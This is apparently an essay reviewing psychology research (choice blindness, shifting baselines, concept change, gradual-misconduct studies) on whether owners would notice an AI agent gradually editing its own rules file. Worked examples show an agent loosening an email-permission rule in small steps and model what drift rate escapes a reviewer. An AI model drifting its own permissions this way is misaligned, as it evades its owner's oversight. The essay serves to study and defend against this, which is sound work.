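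Small steps offer no concealment on this task after half a second, but they could offer a good deal after a month. Forgetting should hurt the detection of small changes most, because a reader needs a fairly exact memory to tell "cakes" from "buns" but only a vague one to tell "cakes" from "rocks". Nobody has measured detection after a month. As an invented example, if it fell from 34% to 5% for close changes but only from 60% to 40% for distant ones, a reader would have a 14% chance of noticing at least one of three small steps and a 40% chance of noticing one large step.

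Swapping one word for a closely related one can still change a text's meaning substantially. By the researchers' measure of relatedness, "before" and "after" are very close, as are "must" and "should", but in a rule about asking permission, either substitution could remove the requirement. Readers were better at noticing changes to words that were relevant to their purpose, which gives some protection, but only to a reviewer who already knows which words the rule depends on.

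### Familiar texts and texts with many versions

Participants in these experiments had several advantages over a periodic reviewer. They knew that words might change, had only a few sentences to remember and waited half a second between readings. Expecting changes probably helps with text as it does with pictures. In an earlier eye-movement experiment, some texts had a word replaced by a synonym before participants reread them. Nobody had asked the readers to look for substitutions, and afterwards they reported being unaware of any.

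An owner reviewing a file has other advantages. The eye-tracking experiment allowed participants one pass through each version, whereas an owner can reread a sentence. An owner who has read a file every month for a year also knows it far better than participants know a text they have seen once.

Two sets of experiments suggest that familiarity with a text does not make readers careless. *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986) describes people who read the same passage several times. They got faster with each reading but did not get worse at spotting strings of letters that were not words, and familiarity made them better at spotting words that did not fit the grammar or the sense. Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992), in *Fluent Rereading*, had people cross out misspellings during four or five readings of a text, with different misspellings each time. These readers also sped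 up, and their detection of errors stayed the same or improved.

A reader can catch an error without remembering the previous version, though, because the error is wrong in itself. The edits that matter in an agent's file are usually correct English and make sense in context, as "Send routine email" does. Experiments on paraphrase suggest that familiarity is less useful for catching edits like that. When people reread a passage whose sentence structure had changed but whose main words and order of ideas had not, they read it as fluently as an exact repetition. Changing the main words slowed them down. This fluency may be part of why an edited file feels like the old one.

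Levy and colleagues' repeated readings come closest to a reviewer's routine, but the errors in them did not build on one another. A web search found no experiment in which people read more than two successive versions of a text, each edited from the last, or reread an edited text after days or weeks. Zimny's readers waited up to four days, but then judged single sentences instead of rereading the text. The text-change experiments also replaced one word at a time, while an agent can delete an exception, merge two rules or move a condition to another paragraph. It is therefore an open question whether readers miss gradual drift in a text more often than an equal change made all at once.

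A simple experiment could test this question. One group would read a page of rules once a week for ten weeks, with one small edit before each new reading. Another group would read the original page for nine weeks, then a version with all nine edits in the tenth. Both groups would end with the same text after the same number of readings. Each week, participants would say whether anything had changed, and in the last week they would also describe what the original rules allowed. The weekly answers would measure how often people notice a change, and the final descriptions would measure whether they still remember the original rules.

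## People handed back altered versions of their own answers

In studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly alter a choice or opinion that a person has given, present it as the person's own, and ask them to explain it. Many people do not object, and some defend the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. These studies come close to testing whether an owner would do better with a rule they wrote or approved than the Glasgow readers did with a stranger's story about a pub.

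*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first such experiment. People chose the more attractive of two women's faces, then explained their choice while holding a photograph. In three of 15 rounds, a card trick gave them the photograph they had rejected. They raised no objection to 87% of the swaps at the time. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson and colleagues, 2006) compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices and found very few differences, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone remembers making the choice.

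### Statements that reversed on the page

People usually care more about moral questions than about which of two strangers is more attractive. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park to fill in a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated statements about general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism.

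Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over a second set. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, stronger glue on the back pulled the slip off. When they later turned back to the first page, they found their own marks next to the second set of statements, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. For example, if a participant had agreed that the state should be "forbidden" from large-scale surveillance of email, the statement now read "permitted".

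The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and to explain their ratings. After each statement, the experimenter summed up the participant's apparent position, so nobody could miss a reversal by skipping the sentence. The researchers counted a reversal as detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it at the time or said afterwards that something had felt wrong.

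Even by that generous standard, participants noticed only 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. The average reversal they missed moved their opinion by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they were not indifferent to those statements. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged transcripts of the explanations. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed.

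This survey is closer than the later ones to the situation of an owner who approves a self-description file that the agent can still edit. In the survey, the mark of approval stayed in place while the sentence beside it changed, just as the owner's approval stays in place when the agent edits the file.

### Election surveys in three countries

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) changed people's answers rather than the statements. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, participants marked how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second form that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The 113 people who received altered forms each had to explain about four altered answers, and they corrected 22% of the altered answers. The experimenter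 then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position.

Participants also marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line before and after the discussion. Their marks moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false total, compared with less than two in a control group of 47. The researchers conclude that 48% were open to changing coalition, but that figure includes people who were undecided at the start. Only 10% switched sides, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

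A study in Argentina replicated the failure to notice but not the change in voting intention. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires in the week before a presidential election. Nobody who had a preferred candidate switched. In their online version, 2,472 people completed a survey with two altered answers each. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

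Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) made less drastic alterations in *Depolarizing American voters*. Before the 2016 election, they asked Americans to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as trustworthiness, then moved the more extreme answers towards the middle. Most people accepted the moderate answers and justified them, but their overall ratings of the candidates did not change.

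| Survey | Alteration | Noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, moral questions, paper | Statement reversed | 47% |
| Sweden, election, paper | Answer moved to the other side | 22% |
| Argentina, election, paper | Answer moved to the other side | 40% |
| Argentina, election, online | Answer moved just past the midpoint | 45% |
| United States, election, paper | Answer moved towards the middle | 12% |
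| United States, election, online | Answer moved towards the middle | 41% |

The two American rates differ by a factor of more than three. Strandberg and colleagues point out that a paper form that rewrites itself is almost unthinkable, whereas everyone has seen software fail. They had also told the online participants to check their answers again. An owner who knows the agent can edit the file, and who opens it to look for edits, is more like the online group. But the online rates may be a little too high because they include people who had simply changed their minds.

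### Whether an altered answer becomes a real opinion

People who defend an altered answer may come to believe it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this with 140 people and then repeated the experiment with 232. Participants answered 12 political questions on a tablet and went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, and participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after a week.

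Within minutes, opinions on the altered questions had moved 12 to 13 points further toward the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than opinions on the unaltered questions. A week later the difference was about five points in the first experiment and seven in the second. These averages include the altered answers that people had corrected, which hardly moved. Of the altered answers people hadn't corrected, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the wrong side of the scale after a week, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people were less likely to correct answers on which their opinions were weaker, and weaker opinions cross the midpoint more easily.

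Half of the participants had to explain their answers, while the others only had to confirm them. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about ten points further toward it in the next few minutes. The researchers take this as evidence that people persuade themselves by arguing. But people who explained their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted one may have been less sure of their views to begin with. When corrected answers are included, explaining added only about three points, a difference that could be due to chance in either experiment.

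Strandberg and colleagues report that Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that swapped faces changed people's preferences briefly, but that the effect was gone a week later.

If something similar happens to owners, an owner who fails to notice a changed rule could come to accept it. For example, an owner might believe the agent was always allowed to send routine email without asking, explain to a colleague why it does so, and end up preferring it that way. The measured shifts suggest the effect would be modest.

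### Firm opinions and large reversals

The best predictor of noticing a change is how extreme the original answer was. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, gave 118 people altered versions of three of their political answers. Participants corrected 58% of the alterations, and were much more likely to correct an answer that had been close to either end of the scale. But even when participants in the moral survey had marked a 1 or a 9, they missed 31% of the reversals.

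Extreme answers also tend to move furthest when someone reverses them, so people might be reacting to the size of the move rather than the strength of their opinion. To separate the two, the 2019 study measured how far past the midpoint each altered mark landed. That distance had a small effect at most. In the Swedish election survey, too, the answers that people corrected had moved no further on average than the ones they left uncorrected.

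People's general descriptions of themselves are less useful for predicting whether they will notice a change. Participants in the moral survey who said they held strong moral opinions noticed no more reversals than others, and political engagement made no difference in the Swedish election survey. Confidence in a specific answer was a better predictor. In the larger of the 2018 experiments, it averaged 77 out of 100 for answers that people went on to correct and 58 for those they let stand. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking also corrected more of the altered answers.

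Knowledge of the subject may help. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) found that financially sophisticated people were better at noticing altered financial decisions, although the 100 participants noticed at most 37% of the alterations overall. An owner with a definite view on whether the agent should ask before sending email is therefore more likely to notice a reversal than one who merely thinks they are careful.

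### Noticing and staying silent

Most of these experiments count an alteration as missed if the participant doesn't object, but some people may notice and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests this in two experiments. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and the computer sometimes showed them the rejected one and asked why they had picked it. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass.

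They could have worked these out after hearing about the trick, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers revealed it. Ten people never objected during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, like much of the earlier research, and its results were less clear. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have noticed more at the time, because their memory for faces was poor. They later picked out barely half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. The researchers estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the unreported swaps across both experiments, but most of those swaps came from the first experiment, which used more memorable photographs.

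The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They widened after swaps whether or not the person objected. With faces, they widened even when the person neither objected nor identified the swap later. People may have noticed the swap without saying so and then forgotten it, or they may have registered a mismatch without being aware of it, as the Glasgow students seemed to when they looked longer at altered phrases they did not report. Rieznik and colleagues prefer the second explanation for their own similar finding that people were less confident in altered answers even when they did not ask to change them. But those answers had moved close to the midpoint, and people may be less confident in such answers anyway.

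In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). They may have looked more closely or felt freer to speak up.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the surveys. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* acknowledges that its results may not fully carry over to tricks with paper. In the moral survey, participants had several chances afterwards to admit suspicion, and Hall and colleagues argue that this would have encouraged people to overstate it. Politeness also does not easily explain opinions that remain changed a week later. Some participants probably kept quiet, so the published rates are best read as upper limits on how often people failed to notice.

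An owner who reads a file alone has nobody to offend, but may still dismiss a change for a reason similar to the belief that a mismatch is "part of the experiment." An owner who knows that the agent updates its own file may notice an unfamiliar rule but accept it, assuming that the software is supposed to work this way.

### Approval of a text that has since changed

These experiments show that people can miss a plain contradiction of something they recently wrote or marked themselves. An owner who approved the original file and trusts that it hasn't changed may not notice even a complete reversal. Participants had answered only minutes earlier, whereas an owner may have approved the file months ago. But participants had no reason to expect an alteration, and an owner may know a rule far better than participants knew their answers.

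The experiments do not show that gradual change is harder to notice, because no answer was altered more than once. The size of an alteration had only a weak effect, which hints that gradual change may be easier to notice, as in the chance model when small steps are as noticeable as large ones. The American paper survey, where answers moved only towards the middle and people corrected just 12%, suggests that gradual change is harder to notice, but it differed from the Swedish surveys in too many respects to be conclusive.

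Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people treat the answers in front of them as evidence of what they think. Someone who sees their own marks on a form reasons that they must have meant them, because otherwise they made several large mistakes. An owner may likewise read a file as a record of their own decisions, and so never check whether they made them.

Even people who objected rarely suspected that anyone had tampered with their answers. In the 2019 study, people explained about 37% of their corrections by saying they had misread something, 34% by complaining about the equipment and 29% by saying they had changed their mind. An owner who is surprised to read "Send email and report afterwards" might likewise assume they had agreed to it at some point. They might also restore the old rule without asking how the new one got there, which would leave the agent free to change it again.

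## Fish stocks, weather and ethics reviews judged by a moving standard

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in a one-page essay that each generation in his field measures losses from the stocks it found at the start of its career, which are already smaller than those the previous generation started with. Each scientist may measure the losses of one working life correctly, yet the profession forgets how many fish there used to be. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. His evidence was an anecdote about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. By the 1990s there were no bluefin tuna there.

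Unlike people who overlook a swapped word or a reversed answer, Pauly's scientists do see a change, so theirs is a reference failure.

Ten years later, researchers tested the idea in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had been depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

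Some of this gap would exist even if nobody forgot anything. A fisher who started in 1990 cannot have watched a stock collapse in 1965, and a longer career offers more chances of an exceptional day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although people in the same communities who had caught them were still alive. This is a better sign of a shifting baseline, because the knowledge existed but had not been passed on. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes later interviews in which older fishers also tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

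### Forgetting across generations and within one life

The shifting baseline syndrome had become a popular idea by 2009, when Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what would count as evidence for it. The environment must have changed, and what people believe about the change must be consistent with biological records. Without such records, a gap between old and young people's accounts of the past could mean only that older people remember it too fondly. If both conditions hold and younger or less experienced people have a different idea of the past, Papworth and colleagues call it generational amnesia. In personal amnesia, someone who lived through the change believes that things were always as they are now.

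Generational amnesia can occur even when everyone has a good memory, because younger people never knew the earlier state. The equivalent in reviewing is a handover. Suppose a file drifts by one unit a week and a new reviewer takes over each year. After three years the file has drifted about 156 units, but even a reviewer with a perfect memory has seen at most about 52 of them.

Evidence on British birds suggests that generational amnesia is more common than personal amnesia. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used a large online survey to compare the public's impressions of ten species with biological data. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), each generation had a different idea of how common the birds used to be. Only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how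 common the birds were at present but remembered no change. Older people were more likely to know how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined and to support protecting them.

Professionals may be less prone to the problem. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* looked for it among environmental managers and found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought six bird species were, had been at their peak or should be. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but the researchers calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. For one species, the baseline showed signs of having moved upwards. Managers can look up old counts, which may partly explain why they differ from the fishers. An agent's owner who has kept no earlier version of the file has nothing similar to check, and so is more like the fishers.

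### Unusual temperatures stop attracting comment

A baseline can also move within a few years, without one generation replacing another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as about the weather if it contained a word from a list. For each county and week of the year, they calculated how far later temperatures departed from the 1981 to 1990 average. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since then, so the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same departure when it was new and when it had become familiar.

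People posted more about unusual weather than about the same weather where it was typical. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week three degrees Celsius below the reference temperature prompted extra posts. This effect disappeared once a county had experienced such cold in the same season for more than five years running. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places.

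From the cold weeks, Moore and colleagues worked out which earlier years people were implicitly using as their standard. In simplified form, the baseline B in year y is a weighted average of the temperatures T between two and eight years earlier:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

The weights add up to one, and the years from two to four back count most. Suppose the temperature rises steadily by r degrees a year. The temperature k years ago was lower than today's by r × k, so the present is warmer than the baseline by r × L, where L is the average lag of the baseline in years. This difference doesn't depend on how long the warming has lasted. With a rise of 0.05 degrees a year and an average lag of four years, each year seems 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after 40 years, when the total rise is two degrees.

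Natural variation easily hides a difference that small. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the 21st century under high emissions. On average, 26% of years were cooler than people would expect, despite very large warming overall.

The same calculation shows when gradual change is harder to notice than abrupt change. If the temperature rises three degrees in one year and stays there, the baseline takes several years to catch up, and people can remark on the difference in the meantime. If it rises three degrees over 60 years, the gap never exceeds a fraction of a degree. A reviewer's moving baseline can hide drift in the same way, unless it moves slowly enough. In the earlier example, each edit moves a rule by 4 and the reviewer objects only to differences greater than 10. If the reviewer's sense of normal lags two versions behind, the rule never seems to have moved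 by more than 8. If it lags three versions behind, the difference reaches 12 and the reviewer objects.

It is less clear that the people in these counties had forgotten the earlier weather. People post what they think is worth mentioning, and someone may remember the milder winters of the 1980s well but be tired of talking about the cold. Moore and colleagues checked whether people had got used to the conditions by measuring the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood tends to be more negative when it is unusually cold or hot, and it remained lower after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, long after people had stopped commenting on them. If owners behave similarly, one who no longer complains about what an agent does may still dislike it.

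Moore and colleagues warn that their results concern average temperatures, and that people may not get used to storms, floods or fires so readily. Similarly, an owner may let gradual changes to an agent's rule pass without comment until one of them has a consequence the owner can't ignore, such as the agent sending an embarrassing email to a client.

### A frozen lake and a rising line

If a change looks small because it is slow, displaying the same record differently might make it look larger. Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Some participants saw a chart of a town's temperature over the years, while others saw a chart showing only whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two datasets so that their correlations matched, according to the post *Informing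 the Boiling Frog*. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature chart did. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The result also held with data from real lakes. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is real but modest, and many people who saw only a temperature curve still thought the change was large.

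Liu, Dubey and colleagues attribute the effect to an illusion of sudden change. A run of winters with ice followed by winters mostly without it seems to contain a turning point, even if the temperature rose smoothly.

An owner could turn an agent's rules into yes-or-no data by asking what each version would require in particular cases. The table does this for the hypothetical email rule, which went from "Always ask before sending email" to "Send email and report afterwards" in five edits. Each cell shows whether the agent must ask the owner first.

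| Email | Version 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of a meeting the owner accepted | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thank-you note in reply to a client | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Routine enquiry to a new supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Acceptance of a contract, where the agent has no doubts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Acceptance of a contract, where the agent has doubts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

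Every edit changes one answer. The change from "important" to "in doubt" looks like a clarification, but it lets the agent accept a contract without asking. These five emails were easy to choose with all the versions in view, however. An owner who had asked only about contracts would have seen no change until version 4, and one who had asked only about deleting files would have seen none.

The climate experiments also measured how large a change seemed, not whether people judged it correctly. If a yes-or-no chart makes a change look sudden when it isn't, people may overestimate a trivial one. An owner who sees a "yes" turn into a "no" still has to decide whether the change matters, and the one in the first line of the table probably doesn't.

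### Rare problems and a wider category

People can shift the line they draw between acceptable and unacceptable even when they have forgotten nothing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board. Each student read 240 short proposals for experiments on volunteers, one at a time, and approved or rejected each. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ethical proposal, volunteers would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant that was described as a remedy for itching but would make them itch.

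For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share fell in stages from a third to about 4%. By the end, this second group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group had not changed. In a similar experiment, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. When faces from the threatening half of the range became rare, students began to classify milder faces as threats.

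The researchers also tested the effect with dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, students called more of the purplish ones blue. Warning students that blue dots would become less common did not prevent this, and neither did telling them to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

In one of these experiments, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% in four stages for some students and all at once for others. Both groups widened their idea of blue by about the same amount. With 37 students in three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that standards shift only when conditions change slowly.

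One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe an older theory of this kind, called range-frequency theory. In its usual form, a judgement J combines an item's position between the lowest and highest values seen (R) with the proportion of items that rank below it (F):

J = wR + (1 − w)F

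A dot exactly halfway between the most purple and the most blue has R = 0.5. Suppose both parts count equally, so w = 0.5. When half of the dots are bluer than this one, F and J are also 0.5. When only 6% are bluer, the dot outranks 94% of the others, so F rises to 0.94 and J to 0.72, and the same dot seems bluer than before. Albrecht and Spektor report a later finding by Levari that fits the theory. The shift shrinks or disappears if the rare category also comes to include more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous items keep their relative position.

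### When the bad cases become common

Levari and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why people working on a social problem may not notice that they are succeeding. The ethics reviewers in their study became stricter as the proposals improved. An owner who worries that an agent's edits are getting worse has the opposite concern, which the experiments with faces and proposals did not test.

One of the dot experiments raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call the borderline dots blue. The theory predicts this, since the halfway dot falls from 0.72 back to 0.5. Applied to an agent's file, the theory suggests that an edit that would have stood out among harmless ones will look ordinary once half of the recent edits are worse. The direct evidence for that prediction comes from 22 students judging the colour of dots. The same plausibly happens with rules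 and permissions, but the ethics-board result is not evidence that reviewers become lenient, because it showed them becoming stricter.

An experiment on repeated exposure to the same offences comes closer to measuring leniency, and it ran for days instead of minutes. Researchers sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoings they had read about before as less unethical than new ones, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. The headlines stayed the same, so the experiment did not test drift. But an owner who reads the same questionable rule every week may likewise come to mind it less, without having learned anything in its favour.

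Other researchers have replicated the original effect with colours. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, did so in a preregistered online experiment, with their plan published in advance. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more successful experiments. The evidence on more complex judgements is less settled. Albrecht and Spektor point out that the effect seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, which is odd if it is a general feature of judgement. FORRT is seeking collaborators to repeat the original work through its page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, which nominates published findings for replication.

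Lyu and colleagues also found that feedback reversed the effect. They analysed the answers of 51 people, each of whom judged dots both with and without a computer telling them after every dot whether they had been right. At first, half of the dots were blue. After 200 dots, the share fell to 10%. Without feedback, people then called more of the borderline dots blue, as in the original study. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue and missed more of the dots that counted as blue. Feedback also reversed the effect when people judged rounded and bumpy shapes.

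The second result matches many earlier studies of rare targets. In a simulated airport security task, for example, people missed a far larger share of the guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when half did. Lyu and colleagues suggest two competing effects. People who notice they are saying "yes" less often than before may start to say it more, while people who learn about their mistakes find that most are false alarms when targets are rare, so they say "yes" less.

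When an owner reviewing an agent's file flags an edit and looks into it, the edit usually turns out to be harmless, so the owner learns of a false alarm, but a missed harmful edit may produce no feedback for months. If Lyu and colleagues are right about the two pressures, this imbalance should make the owner flag less over time. The owner could then become lenient while harmful edits are still rare, before they are common enough to shift the standard as the rising share of blue dots did.

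The experiments with dots, faces and proposals all took place in single sessions, with one item directly after another. A reanalysis of Levari and colleagues' data found that the influence of each item, and of the person's answer to it, on the judgements that followed could explain the size of the shift. This influence was present even when the mix of items stayed the same. If this is the whole explanation, the effect may be strong for someone who reads a hundred edits in one sitting and weak for someone who reads one edit a week. Nobody has shown that the boundary stays where it was when a person comes back a week later.

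### A forgotten original and a moved boundary

A reviewer who has forgotten the original email rule may approve version 5, and so may one whose idea of an acceptable rule has changed. The two would behave differently in other situations.

| Situation | Reviewer who has forgotten the original | Reviewer whose boundary has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads the original rule | Sees the full drift and objects | Sees the full drift and may still approve |
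| Hands over to a new reviewer | The new reviewer knows even less about the past | The new reviewer's standard has not shifted |
| Harmful edits become more common | No difference in itself | Borderline edits pass more easily |
| Meets an edit they once rejected | Rejects it again | May approve it |

The second row is awkward for organizations because, if they replace the reviewer every year, no single reviewer sees the file's whole history. But a new reviewer hasn't read months of slightly worse edits, and may be shocked by a permission that the previous reviewer had stopped noticing. If somebody had kept the original, the new reviewer could bring this fresh standard and also learn what the file used to say. A written standard would not stop the boundary from moving, though, if the organization relaxed the standard too.

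The two explanations also differ on whether it matters how often a person reads an agent's notes. Suppose a rule drifts by about one unit a week, and the reader has forgotten the original and objects only to differences greater than 10. If they compare the rule with how it stood three months ago, the difference is about 13 units, and they will object whether they read weekly or monthly. If they compare it with how it stood three readings ago, a monthly reader sees a difference of about 13 units and objects, but a weekly reader sees only three and does not. The weather data cannot show which comparison people make, because everyone experiences the weather at the same rate. A baseline that spans several years of weather is also weak evidence of how many weeks of notes a person can remember.

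If the boundary moves, the number of units matters less than what else the reader has seen. If a weekly reader reads only a few edits at a time, each edit should have little effect on how they judge the next. But that reader sees each questionable rule four times as often as a monthly reader, and repeated reading made the corporate offences seem less serious.

Levari and colleagues compared judgements of similar items early and late in a session, and an owner can use the same method to find out which problem they have. Someone else could add a few unlabelled edits from the first month to a later review. If the owner now approves edits they once rejected, and has no new reason to trust the agent, their boundary has moved. If they reject the edits again but have approved a current rule that allows the same thing, they have probably lost track of what the rule originally said.

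## Auditors shown gradually inflated estimates

An accountant approves a client's honest accounts for three years, and in the fourth year the client suddenly breaks the law in places. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, argued that the accountant would be much less likely to refuse to sign the same fourth-year accounts if the client had bent the rules a little in the second year and a little more in the third. They compared this to slow changes that people miss in pictures, and tested the idea on people who were paid to check estimates. Their published results strongly supported it, but in 2025 Bazerman disowned the paper's claims because an attempt to repeat one of the experiments had not confirmed the result. The original is still worth describing in detail because few experiments put people so nearly in a reviewer's position.

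### Pennies in a jar

In the first experiment, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. They began with three practice jars and learned the true amounts, because people tend to underestimate how much money a jar holds. They guessed the amount themselves for 16 rounds, then spent the next 16 as "approvers", accepting or rejecting an estimate shown below each photograph. To accept, they signed an on-screen statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount.

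The jar always held about $10. For half of the approvers, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, starting in the second, and reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates. The experimenter made up all these estimates. Approvers knew only that an estimate might come from the experimenter or from another participant. The final 16 rounds used real participants' guesses so that this was true.

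Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and approvers lost $5 if they had accepted a checked estimate that was more than 10% off. They got no feedback until the experiment ended. Gino and Bazerman chose these payments to resemble the position of an auditor, who has a financial reason to please the client but faces a heavy penalty if someone discovers that the accounts are false.

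In the last six rounds, the group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of the estimates, compared with 24% for the group that had seen a sudden jump. Later experiments changed how approvers were paid.

| What approvers earned | People | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission with a possible penalty, first experiment | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| Commission with a possible penalty, later experiment | 73 | 56% | 32% |
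| Fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct decision | 65 | 19% | 3% |

The bottom row is based on few people. Only 32 of the 65 saw the gradual rise, and no more than eight of them approved the estimate in any one round.

These rates also leave out the rounds in which the estimates were climbing, for which the paper gives no approval rates. By the fourth round, the gradual estimates were already more than 10% too high, so approvers in that group had seven false estimates to reject before the other group saw any. Someone who refused to sign at $12 and $13 but gave in at $14 would look the same in the results as someone who never objected. An owner reviewing an agent's file may need to object only once, early on, to stop a rule from drifting. Even at face value, the results show only that people approved the end state more often after a slow rise, not that they were less likely to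 object at any point.

The gradual group's low approval rate in round 11, the first of those six rounds, is also puzzling. Only 26% approved the $14 estimate, but 61% approved practically the same estimate in round 12. The estimate had risen by just the usual 40 cents or so in round 11. Gino and Bazerman suggest that approvers may have grown less sensitive as violations were repeated, but this group had already been seeing inflated estimates for several rounds. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in the round 11 photograph.

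### Whether approvers failed to notice

Approvers may have signed because they did not detect that the estimates were rising, or because they noticed the rise and accepted it. The paper's title implies that they did not notice, and Gino and Bazerman offer several pieces of evidence that this was at least part of the explanation.

In one experiment, 74 people decided whether to approve estimates over 12 rounds, then guessed the amounts themselves and were paid only for guesses within 10% of the truth. Those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen a sudden jump guessed $10.23. The gradual rise seems to have changed people's idea of what a $10 jar looks like, as a shifting baseline would. But someone who believes a jar holds $11.14 should still reject any estimate above about $12.25, and 59% of the gradual group had just approved one of $14. The shift in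 belief is too small to explain most of those approvals.

In another experiment, 148 people filled in incomplete words after deciding whether to approve the estimates. A fragment such as "FR" followed by three blanks could become "fraud" or "fruit". People who had seen the gradual rise averaged 0.96 words related to dishonesty, compared with 1.34 among those who had seen the jump. The gradual-rise group had also decided faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 7.4. Gino and Bazerman took both results as signs that the process was partly unconscious.

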